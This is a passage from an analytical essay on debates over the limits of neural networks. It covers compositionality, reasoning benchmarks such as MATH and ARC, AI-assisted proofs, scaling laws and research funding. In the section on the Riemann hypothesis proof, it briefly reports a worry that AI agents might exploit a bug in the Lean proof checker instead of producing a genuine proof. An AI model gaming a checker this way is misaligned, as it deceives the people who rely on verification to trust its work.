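The documented effect of this debate is on what academics studied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counted more than 2,600 citations of Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper, and SCAN led to further benchmarks. CFQ, PCFG and COGS, all from about 2019 and 2020, test new combinations in database queries, list operations and English sentences respectively. These benchmarks are fairly direct evidence of influence, because researchers built them to test systematic generalisation.

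There is much less evidence about funding. DARPA gave the absence of common sense as its reason for a four-year programme, but no comparable document links a large programme to compositionality. The SCAN paper's acknowledgements list seventeen researchers, including Marcus, but no grant. Facebook, which had a large stake in deep learning, was paying Baroni, and SCAN simplifies tasks from a Facebook project, so the company was supporting one of the best-known tests of deep learning's weaknesses. This shows that Facebook tolerated research into those weaknesses, and perhaps found it useful, but not that its managers shared the doubts about compositionality or moved any of their budget because of them.

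Benchmarks can also exaggerate the limits they were built to test. A test looks more worthwhile when existing systems fail it, so the researchers who release one have little reason to spend weeks improving those systems. Csordás and colleagues found that the baselines published with several of these datasets mostly used settings copied from machine translation. Transformers scored 35% on COGS partly because training was stopped too early, so anyone who chose a research topic in 2020 because of that score was partly misled by the training setup.

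## Reasoning, mathematics and programming

The longest answer in SCAN has 48 actions. A proof or a program can run to thousands of steps, most of which depend on earlier ones, so anyone who doubted that networks could combine familiar words had even more reason to doubt that they could reason. Some critics held that networks only match patterns. Others thought that errors accumulate over a long chain of steps, or that no amount of observation can teach a machine about causes. These claims need separate evidence, since a network that makes no errors in a long calculation may still be unable to tell whether a drug works.

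By the end of 2026 AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and much of the argument had moved to whether the successful systems counted as neural networks.

### Chollet's product manager

François Chollet, an engineer at Google, wrote Keras, a widely used software library for deep learning. In May 2017 he published *The limitations of deep learning* on the Keras blog. He argued that even with millions of software descriptions written by a product manager, each paired with the code engineers had written to match, nobody could train a network to "simply read a product description and generate the appropriate codebase". He wrote that anything that needs reasoning or long-term planning was "out of reach for deep learning models, no matter how much data" they had. He thought it "tremendously difficult" for a network to learn even a sorting algorithm.

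This claim about what neural networks cannot learn is better than most because it specifies the systems, the ability and the data, and the phrase "no matter how much" leaves little doubt about the time frame.

Chollet's reason was geometrical. A network turns its input into a point in a space with many dimensions, and each layer moves the points smoothly, a little like uncrumpling a paper ball. Training determines where points go only in regions that contain many examples. He called this "local generalization". He wrote that people are capable of "extreme generalization" and can use physics to land a rocket on the moon within a few attempts, while a network would need thousands or millions of trial launches.

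Chollet wrote that most programs have no equivalent network of practical size, that training may not find the network where one exists, and that the right data may be missing. He proved none of these claims. The first also matters less for a network that runs many times. A language model generates a word or part of a word, adds it to the preceding text, and runs again on the result, so it can spread a long computation over thousands of passes. Choosing each word is also a discrete step, so the whole process is not one smooth transformation.

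Chollet did not expect deep learning to keep improving quickly even where it worked. Marcus opened his 2018 paper by quoting Chollet's remark from December 2017 that vision and speech had "entered diminishing returns territory".

### Errors that pile up

Yann LeCun made the best-known argument about long sequences of steps in talks in 2023. If a language model gets each step wrong with probability e, independently of the other steps, its chance of getting n steps right in a row is (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 1%, the chance is about 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000.

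The formula assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. If it checks each step and repairs 99 of every 100 errors, the effective error rate falls to 0.01%, and the chance of 1,000 correct steps rises to 90%. How many steps a model can complete correctly therefore depends on how often it detects its own errors, which only experiments can measure.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. They used four puzzles that can be made harder step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero as the puzzles grew,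 and giving them the algorithm hardly helped. Near the point where accuracy reached zero, they also wrote less reasoning, although they had not reached their length limit.

A rebuttal appeared within days. Alex Lawsen wrote it with Anthropic's model Claude Opus, which he listed as an author. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* pointed out that the full answers to the largest puzzles were too long for the models to write and that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the models had lost marks on tasks that could not be done. When asked for a program that prints the moves for the 15-disk puzzle, models wrote one. Lawsen later said that he had meant the paper partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes.

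The objection about impossible puzzles is correct. The objection about length is correct for 15 disks, which take 32,767 moves. At roughly ten tokens a move (a token is a word or part of one), the answer would need over 300,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. But ten disks take only 1,023 moves, which fit easily, and the models failed there too. However, a model that used the right method but got one move in 200 wrong would complete 1,023 moves without error only 0.6% of the time, so a score of zero is weak evidence that a model cannot reason. The drop in written reasoning is harder to explain in these ways.

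That November, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, by Meyerson and colleagues, reported a perfect solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a language model produced a single move, and each move was chosen by a vote across several calls. The researchers split the task this way and supplied the strategy, much as people had shown a model how to split SCAN commands. Their result shows that engineers can stop errors from piling up, but a model working alone might still have failed.

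### Pearl and "curve fitting"

Judea Pearl of UCLA, who won the Turing Award largely for showing how machines could reason with probabilities, also spent decades studying cause and effect. "All the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting," he said in Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018). He considered it a mathematical fact that associations alone are not enough for reasoning about actions.

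The full argument is in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018). It sorts questions into three levels:

- Association: what does seeing X tell me about Y? Pearl writes this as P(y | x).
- Intervention: what will happen to Y if I set X? This is P(y | do(x)).
- Counterfactuals: given what happened, what would Y have been if X had been different?

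Pearl's rule is that answering a question requires information from the same level or a higher one. Facts about interventions "cannot be inferred from passive observations alone, regardless of how big the data".

Suppose X and Y always match, and each is 0 half the time and 1 half the time. If X causes Y, setting X to 1 makes Y equal to 1 every time. If a hidden third factor sets both, forcing X to 1 leaves Y at 1 only half the time. Both possibilities produce the same observations, so no learner can tell them apart from observation alone.

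Causal assumptions make some of these questions answerable. In this invented hospital, half of the patients are severely ill:

| Patients | Share given the drug | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Mild cases | 20% | 90% | 80% |

The drug helps patients in both severity groups, but only 58% of those who took it recovered, against 70% of those who did not, because doctors gave it mostly to the sickest. Weighting each group's recovery rate by the group's share of all patients corrects for this, and gives 70% with the drug and 55% without. In Pearl's notation, P(y | do(x)) is the sum over z of P(y | x, z)P(z), where z is severity. The records do not show that severity is the right factor to adjust for. Someone has to know that it affects both treatment and recovery, and that no other factor does.

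Pearl's theorem is sound, and it applies to any learner that only observes, including a person. It is a weak argument against deep learning, which is not limited to passive observation. A language model's training text contains many reports of drug trials and other experiments, so by Pearl's own rule it contains information about interventions. An AI agent that changes one line of a program and runs it again is also carrying out an intervention.

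Pearl drew part of this distinction in Amstat News (2023). ChatGPT had correctly explained that a prisoner facing a firing squad would have died even if one soldier had held his fire, because the other would have shot him. Pearl replied that ChatGPT has no causal model and would not apply the lesson to a problem with the same structure, such as inoculation. He also distinguished learning from texts about causes from learning from the data of actual firing squads. That distinction is fair and consistent with the theorem, but it allows that a network could answer "what if" questions, which his 2018 paper had said current learning machines could not answer. He proposed a better test in Quanta Magazine, a robot scientist that plans an experiment and finds new answers to open scientific questions.

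### MATH, from 6.9% to 50.3%

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 problems from American school mathematics competitions, in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. The language models they tested got between 3.0% and 6.9% of the answers right. They also gave several university students 20 problems each. One student who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

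Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that bigger budgets and more parameters would be "impractical for achieving strong mathematical reasoning if scaling trends continue". At the rate they saw, a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40% accuracy. This figure can be reproduced from GPT-2's results. As the model grew from 0.1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters, its accuracy rose from 5.4% to 6.9%, or about 1.3 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. Getting from 6.9% to 40% at that rate takes 26 more tenfold increases. The forecast therefore extrapolated across 26 powers of ten from a trend measured over a 15-fold range of sizes.

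Fifteen months later, Google researchers reached 50.3%. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes how they further trained PaLM, a general language model, on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. The resulting model, Minerva, wrote out its steps and had no calculator or other tool. The researchers had it answer each problem many times and took the most common answer.

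| Model | Parameters | Single answer | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 8 billion | 1.5% | – |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 8.8% | – |
| Minerva | 8 billion | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| Minerva | 62 billion | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| Minerva | 540 billion | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The table shows how much each change contributed. Making PaLM more than 60 times larger added about 7 points. Further training on technical text added another 25 points to the largest model, and voting added 17 more. The smallest Minerva scored higher than the largest PaLM.

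Hendrycks and colleagues were thus right that size alone would not be enough. It is less clear whether they were right that large gains would probably need new algorithms. Minerva's network design was unchanged, and most of the gain came from data. Voting and written steps were arguably new methods, but very simple ones. Written steps had lowered accuracy in the 2021 experiments because the models were too weak, so a reader who dropped the idea because of that result would have been misled. The MATH paper also contained early evidence that more mathematical training could help, since it had let a small model match one 130 times its size.

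Minerva's scores count only final answers, so some of the correct ones may have come from bad reasoning.

### ARC, a test designed to resist memory

Chollet wanted a test on which neither memory nor large amounts of training data would help. Chollet (2019) presented it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. One of Chollet's puzzles has a red object that moves towards a blue one until they touch. Here is a simplified version, with R for red, B for blue and dots for empty cells:

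| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | `R . . . B` | `. . . R B` |
| Example 2 | `B . . . . R` | `B R . . . .` |
| Test | `. R R . . B .` | ? |

Most people will answer `. . . R R B .`, treating the two red cells as one object. The examples fit another rule equally well, "put a single red cell next to the blue one", but following it would lose a cell. People prefer the first rule because they expect objects to stay whole. Chollet listed the assumptions ARC relies on, including the persistence of objects, basic geometry and counting up to about ten. The puzzles use no language. The original set had 1,000, and he kept 200 private so that developers could not prepare for them.

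He wrote that ARC did not appear "approachable by any existing machine learning technique (including Deep Learning)". This claim was limited to techniques that existed at the time and was much milder than the one in his 2017 essay. He suggested designing a small programming language for grid operations by hand, then searching for a program in that language that fits the examples. He also warned that his claims were "highly speculative" and that ARC might be solvable through unintelligent shortcuts.

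*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives a history of the test, which the foundation now runs. For the first few years, the results supported Chollet. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and this approach dominated for another three years. Deep learning overtook it in 2024, when the best entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a network keeps adjusting its weights during the test, using the puzzle's examples. Around the same time, OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 made large gains by writing out long chains of thought.

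Chollet and his colleagues then released two harder versions of the test. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the grids but requires more steps of reasoning. People take about five minutes to solve a puzzle, up from 30 seconds. ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules. The score depends on how few actions a player takes compared with people, and thinking between actions doesn't count against it.

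| Date | Version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | About 20%, the contest winner |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5%, the best contest entry |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 24%, the contest winner |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Below 1%, the leading models |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7%, GPT-6 Astra |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25%, the contest winner |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 100%, GPT-6.2 Astra with special software |

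The September result comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The run cost $26,000 and used the organisation's standard software, which lets a model keep notes as it plays. EconoTimes (2026) reported that the same model reached 99.9% with a different setup, called a provider adapter. The December results appear in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), and the 100% score also depended on an adapter. The 37-point gap between setups means that a score on this test depends on both the model and the software around it.

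High scores on the earlier versions may also reflect training on similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that developers' models were trained on large numbers of them, deliberately or not. As evidence, it quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3, which used ARC's colour code (3 for green, 6 for magenta) although nobody had mentioned ARC or given it the code. This shows that the model had seen ARC data, but not how much of its score depended on that.

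The foundation has also tried to defend part of Chollet's original claim, writing in April 2026 that language models that answer without a reasoning stage still do badly even on ARC-AGI-1. If so, he was right about networks that go straight from input to output, but wrong that deep learning could not achieve reasoning.

Chollet also made the hopeful prediction that a system which solved ARC as well as people do could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. That now looks doubtful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

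### Mathematics and programming in late 2026

In July 2025 the best AI system solved about 5% of Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of problems hard enough to occupy professional mathematicians. In September 2026 QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% and that Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, had declared the tier saturated.

AI has also solved problems whose answers nobody knew. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, OpenAI had written its results in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

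Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. Bernhard Riemann had proposed it in 1859, and it strictly limits how far the number of primes can stray from a smooth estimate. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, with no ordinary paper. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics). They had established four things:

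- The formal statement is Mathlib's own version of the hypothesis, which experts had already examined.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
- It proves exactly that statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
- Several separate proof checkers accept it, including two that come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

A person played a large part in the reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) says that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report in which Konstantin Kakaes contrasts Alpöge's months of guidance with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of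 which came from a single prompt.

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving about 535,000 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. Chollet had in mind writing a program from a product manager's description, which leaves open many questions about the program's behavior that Claude could answer here by looking at the old code. But coding agents also write working programs from plain descriptions every day, although they make mistakes and people still correct them. Chollet was wrong to say that more data would never make this possible.

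### Did the critics win after all?

Some critics reply that the successful systems may be the hybrids they wanted, because these systems often use search, run code or send their proofs to a checker, all of which are symbolic. Marcus argued this in his July 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*. One can test this argument by checking how the systems perform without the symbolic part, and whether that part does what the critics said networks could not.

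Minerva had no symbolic part, unless vote counting qualifies as one. The International Mathematical Olympiad allows a clearer comparison between systems with and without a symbolic part. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard, a result that Nature published in November 2025, according to Lean's website. One of them, AlphaProof, used the proof checker Lean to check its steps, and people had to translate the problems into Lean first. In 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard working in ordinary language without a proof checker, so a symbolic part was not necessary, at least for olympiad problems.

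Reasoning models answer examination questions without the programs that graded their answers during training. Critics can still point out that the training relied on those programs, which are usually symbolic. ARC Prize Foundation observes that reasoning models do best in fields with an exact test of correctness, such as mathematics and code.

The fact that a computer runs the code a network writes is poor support for the critics. Computers could run programs long before deep learning. Chollet had said that networks could not learn to write programs, and a network that writes a correct one has done so whether or not a computer then runs it.

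The reply is stronger for the Riemann proof. According to Torres, Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so without Lean nobody could have trusted the result within a day, or perhaps at all. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who built one of the checkers, describes a worry that AI agents might exploit a bug in Lean instead of writing a real proof, though he had not seen one do so unless asked. That is a good reason to want symbolic checkers, but it concerns how people come to trust a proof, and mathematicians also use Lean on each other's work. We don't know whether Claude could have found the argument without Lean's feedback.

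ARC is the critics' strongest case. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of methods, concludes that the best ones combine learned representations with explicit composition and efficient search. Chollet wanted such a combination from early on, and VentureBeat's *Understanding the limits of deep learning* describes pattern recognition by networks as part of his first plan. His specific proposal did less well, since search over hand-written operations led only until 2024.

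The reply is therefore correct for some systems but not others. As in Marcus's debate with Bengio, the answer depends partly on what counts as symbolic.

### Money for reasoning by other means

IBM announced in September 2017 that it would spend $240 million over ten years on a joint laboratory with MIT. One stated aim was to improve machine learning and reasoning, so that AI could move beyond specialised tasks. The laboratory would also study hardware, uses in industry and the economic effects of AI. As with Allen's $125 million, it is hard to tell from the total how much went to research on reasoning.

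The laboratory did become a centre for neurosymbolic work. In 2019 Mao and colleagues published *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, which describes a system that answers questions about pictures of coloured blocks, such as whether two objects have the same shape. A network recognises the objects, and a symbolic program works through the question. The system got about 99% of answers right, but ordinary networks had already passed 95% on the same benchmark. Its main advantages were that it needed less data and that people could follow its steps. Those are real benefits, but critics had promised abilities that networks would otherwise lack.

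The view that neural networks only match patterns had support near the top of DARPA. John Launchbury, who ran the agency's information technology office until 2017, called them "spreadsheets on steroids", as TOPBOTS reported. In 2022 DARPA started a programme called Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning. It wanted systems reliable enough for military missions, and argued that networks trained on data alone were too opaque and fragile for that. A network that reasons very well most of the time could still be too unreliable for such missions, so later successes in mathematics do not show that the programme was a mistake.

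Funders also supported research on causation. Pearl's 2018 paper acknowledges grants from DARPA, the National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research. By then he had worked on causation for about 25 years, so the grants are poor evidence that his attack on deep learning had persuaded the agencies.

The clearest link between funding and a claim about what neural networks cannot learn is also one of the smallest. Chollet wrote in 2019 that he would measure his success by whether ARC could "divert the attention" of some researchers from beating people at tests of skill. The first contest offered $20,000. By 2024 a foundation that Chollet had set up with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop was offering more than $1 million in prizes, and 1,430 teams entered. Chollet got the attention he wanted, but much of it went into deep learning, which produced the strongest results that year.

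Lean, the symbolic tool that has contributed most to AI mathematics, came from outside these programmes. Leonardo de Moura began it at Microsoft Research in 2013 to check proofs and software. Volunteers, many of them mathematicians, later built most of Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library.

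## The opposite belief, that larger networks would suffice

While DARPA and IBM paid for other ways of reasoning, a few companies spent larger sums on the belief that neural networks mainly needed to grow. The milder version of this belief is that methods which can use more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. The stronger version is that existing kinds of network will reach AGI if they are large enough. Few researchers held the stronger version. In the 2022 survey, only 17% of language researchers expected scaling to solve practically every important problem even in their own field. But a laboratory with a rich backer could pursue scaling without persuading other researchers.

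### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results. On 13 March 2019 he published the best-known case for the milder version. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, bases it on four observations about the history of AI:

1. Researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into AI systems.
2. This always helps in the short term.
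3. In the long run it stops helping, and even holds back progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which puts more computing power into search and learning.

Sutton argues that because computing gets exponentially cheaper, methods that can use more of it outperform others over a period slightly longer than a typical research project. He concludes that researchers should build in only general methods for discovering knowledge and leave out their own ideas about space, objects or symmetries.

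His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a 1970s DARPA speech-recognition competition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

Sutton relies on only four cases, which he chose knowing how they had turned out. They also contain more human knowledge than he allows. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, judged positions with rules that engineers and grandmasters had tuned by hand. Sutton notes that modern vision networks keep convolution, which is an assumption built in by people. In *A Better Lesson*, published six days later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) took up this point and replied that neural networks still relied heavily on human ingenuity, both in their design and in the preparation of their data. Sutton could answer that convolution is far more general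 than a rule about chess openings, which is true, but his essay doesn't explain how a researcher can tell in advance which assumptions are general enough.

The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites two later studies in support of Sutton. In one, general techniques for stabilising training did significantly better than techniques specific to reinforcement learning. The other found that twenty years of computer-vision papers had followed Sutton's principles. The first is better evidence because it compares results, whereas researchers may follow a principle because their colleagues do.

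The premise about cheap computing matters most for funding. In *AI and Compute* (2018), OpenAI estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows 1.4-fold a year. Better chips for neural networks explain some of the difference, but laboratories were also buying many more chips and running them for longer. How soon Sutton's lesson came true therefore depended on how many people were willing to pay for the computing.

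Sutton did not claim that larger language models would be enough. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said he doubted it because these models learn by imitating what people have written. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

### What the scaling laws predict

In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI quantified the benefits of size in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) by measuring how a language model's loss changes as the model grows. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that word when given the first three. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and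 a probability of 10% gives 2.30. The loss for a whole text is the average over all its tokens.

As the software podcast CoRecursive summarises the finding, loss falls as a power law in computing power, data and parameters. When neither data nor training time is the bottleneck, the formula for parameters is:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary and word positions. A network with 1.5 billion parameters, the size of GPT-2, gets a loss of about 2.30. One with 175 billion, the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, gets about 1.60. The typical probability (the geometric mean) that the network assigns to the right token therefore rises from 10% to 20%. Halving the loss by size alone takes a network about 9,000 times larger.

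This was a good forecast. The largest network in the study had about 1.5 billion parameters, and when GPT-3 appeared four months later its loss was close to the trend. The forecast had to extend the trend by only about two powers of ten, compared with 26 for the MATH forecast.

The formula predicts a model's loss, but not its particular abilities. Going from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters lowers the predicted loss by 18%. Over the same range, the GPT-3 paper reports that accuracy on two-digit addition rose from about half to 100%. The scoring may explain part of the jump, because an answer counts only if every digit is right. If digit errors are independent, a model that gets each digit right 80% of the time gets 51% of three-digit answers right, and one that gets each digit right 99% of the time gets 97%.

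The 2020 paper also recommended using most of any extra computing power for larger networks, which was poor advice. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, found that network size and data should grow at about the same rate. This meant that people who were right about scale had been making their networks too large for two years. The team's model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat their earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with roughly the same computing power.

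### How OpenAI came to spend on language models

OpenAI was already planning to spend billions before Sutton's essay and the scaling laws were published, so they cannot have persuaded it to do so. On 11 March 2019, OpenAI announced that it was setting up a profit-making arm because it would need to invest billions of dollars, partly in computing. Sutton published his essay two days later. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July, half a year before the scaling laws were published.

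By 2018 OpenAI already expected AGI to be expensive. In its April charter that year, it anticipated "needing to marshal substantial resources". In December Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left the board, wrote to the others that the project needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Neither statement was specifically about language, and OpenAI's most prominent projects that year included a robotic hand and a team of programs that played the video game Dota 2.

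OpenAI gave a fuller account in March 2024, writing that it had realised in early 2017 that AGI would take vast quantities of computing power. It wrote this seven years later, in reply to a lawsuit by Musk, when it had an interest in showing that he had understood the need for money. Musk's email, which OpenAI published with the account, is better evidence, at least of what Musk thought.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the May 2020 paper on GPT-3, gives the reason for choosing language models. Loss had fallen smoothly with size, and the paper presents it as plausible that the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt would improve in the same way. This is the clearest case of the scaling laws being given as a reason for a large model, although the people who gave that reason were already building one.

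An email made public in an antitrust case against Google shows why Microsoft wanted to invest in OpenAI. In June 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that he had been wrong to dismiss OpenAI's and DeepMind's game-playing systems. He said Microsoft had taken about six months to reproduce Google's BERT because its infrastructure was not good enough, and that he had become "very, very worried". Nadella forwarded the email to the finance chief to explain why he wanted the deal. Fear of falling behind Google therefore influenced the investment. The email also shows some belief in scale, since Scott would probably not have worried about Google's infrastructure if he had thought large models were useless, but it contains no forecast that they would reach AGI.

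### What Google, DeepMind and Meta chose

Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and the company was using BERT in its search engine by the end of 2019. It built the far larger PaLM in 2022, so it must have seen some value in scaling. But Google already profited from using language models in search, where they did not answer questions at length, and it did not offer the public a chatbot until after ChatGPT's release.

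DeepMind spent heavily on a different approach. Its British accounts show a loss of £477 million for 2019, when it was best known for reinforcement learning in games and for predicting the shapes of proteins. In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), four of its researchers, including Sutton, proposed that maximising reward could by itself produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. This claim is as broad as any made for language models and, like them, specifies no size, quantity of data or date. DeepMind had nevertheless built a large language model, Gopher, by the end of that year.

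In 2022, Yann LeCun of Meta (called Facebook until 2021) argued that enlarging language models would not be enough. The company still released one the size of GPT-3 to researchers. Its largest speculative expense was its virtual and augmented reality division, which lost $13.7 billion in 2022. LeCun's doubts may have made it easier for Meta to hold back on language models, but nothing in those accounts shows that they did. Meta later changed course, and Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* reports that LeCun left after the company committed further to multi-billion-dollar investments in language models.

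### Comparing the sums

| Commitment | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, 2019 | $1 billion | Everything OpenAI did, with Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider |
| DARPA's AI Next campaign, 2018 | More than $2 billion | Existing and new programmes over several years |
| Paul Allen's commitment to AI2, 2018 | $125 million | A whole laboratory for three years |
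| DARPA's award to Oregon State | $8.7 million | One team for four years, including salaries |
| One training run of GPT-3, 2020 | About $4.6 million | Rented computing only, as estimated by the cloud company Lambda |

Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI is more fairly compared with DARPA's whole Machine Common Sense programme, which probably cost around $79 million, or about a thirteenth as much, than with AI Next. AI Next was twice the size of Microsoft's investment, but it funded much other work, while OpenAI could direct all of its money at one goal. Much of Microsoft's money also came back to it as payment for computing, so the deal cost it less than $1 billion.

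The table's last row shows that a public agency could have paid for a model the size of GPT-3 in 2020. Renting the computing would have cost about half as much as Oregon State's award. Staff, data, failed runs and the smaller models OpenAI trained first would have multiplied that cost. Even so, lack of money was not the only reason no agency trained such a model.

The opportunity did not last. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, almost as much as Allen had committed over three years.

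### Did research narrow?

*A Narrowing of AI Research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) measured the range of topics in AI papers and found that diversity had stagnated in recent years. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range than academic papers and had more influence. Company researchers specialised in deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power. Stagnation is a weaker finding than the "narrowing" in the title. A field may also stop branching out because it has found something that works, so the measurement can't show that anyone abandoned a promising idea.

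The gap in resources is easier to establish. In *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) found that companies' models in 2021 were on average 29 times larger than universities'. They also compared the $340 billion that industry spent on AI worldwide that year with the $1.5 billion spent by American government agencies outside defence. The spending comparison exaggerates the gap in research, because the industry figure is global and includes products and acquisitions, while the government figure covers only the United States.

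AAAI (2025) reports that more and more researchers work for companies, where hardware is easier to get. It devotes a chapter to the diversity of research approaches, and its chapter on reasoning calls formal methods with guarantees of correctness "considerably less in vogue" than generative AI. The chairs of the reasoning chapter work on such methods, so they have a stake in the complaint, but their colleagues seem to partly agree. In the panel's survey, 61.8% of those who answered the question thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. Only about 55% of respondents chose to answer questions on reasoning, and people who care about the subject were probably more likely to.

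In the same survey, 76% doubted that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. If researchers had simply worked on what they believed in, alternatives should have been flourishing. Access to hardware, jobs and publishable results probably kept many working on approaches they did not expect to lead to AGI. At the AAAI conference that year, a task force began holding roundtables on other directions. *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) draws on those roundtables. It comes from the Computing Community Consortium, which advises on research priorities in computer science, so some of the field's institutions were at least looking for alternatives.

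### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026 OpenAI published its own figures on how much of AI's progress came from better pretraining, which outsiders had only been able to guess at for years. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes most AI methods as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a network to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large amount of data. He also proposed that laboratories use the loss as a shared measure for safety standards.

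GPT-3.5 predicted text from OpenAI's own code with a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 with a loss of about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The article also reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results for the research group METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times faster.

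The evidence fully supports neither side. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 was barely better at prediction than GPT-4, a model almost three years older. Language models learned to reason through long problems in those years, and he attributes OpenAI's progress almost entirely to later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures at about the time developers began using more reinforcement learning and letting models think for longer. Anyone who had expected larger pretrained networks alone to deliver those gains was wrong. But developers added more training and computing, which is close to what Sutton had recommended and far from the hand-built structure that many critics wanted.

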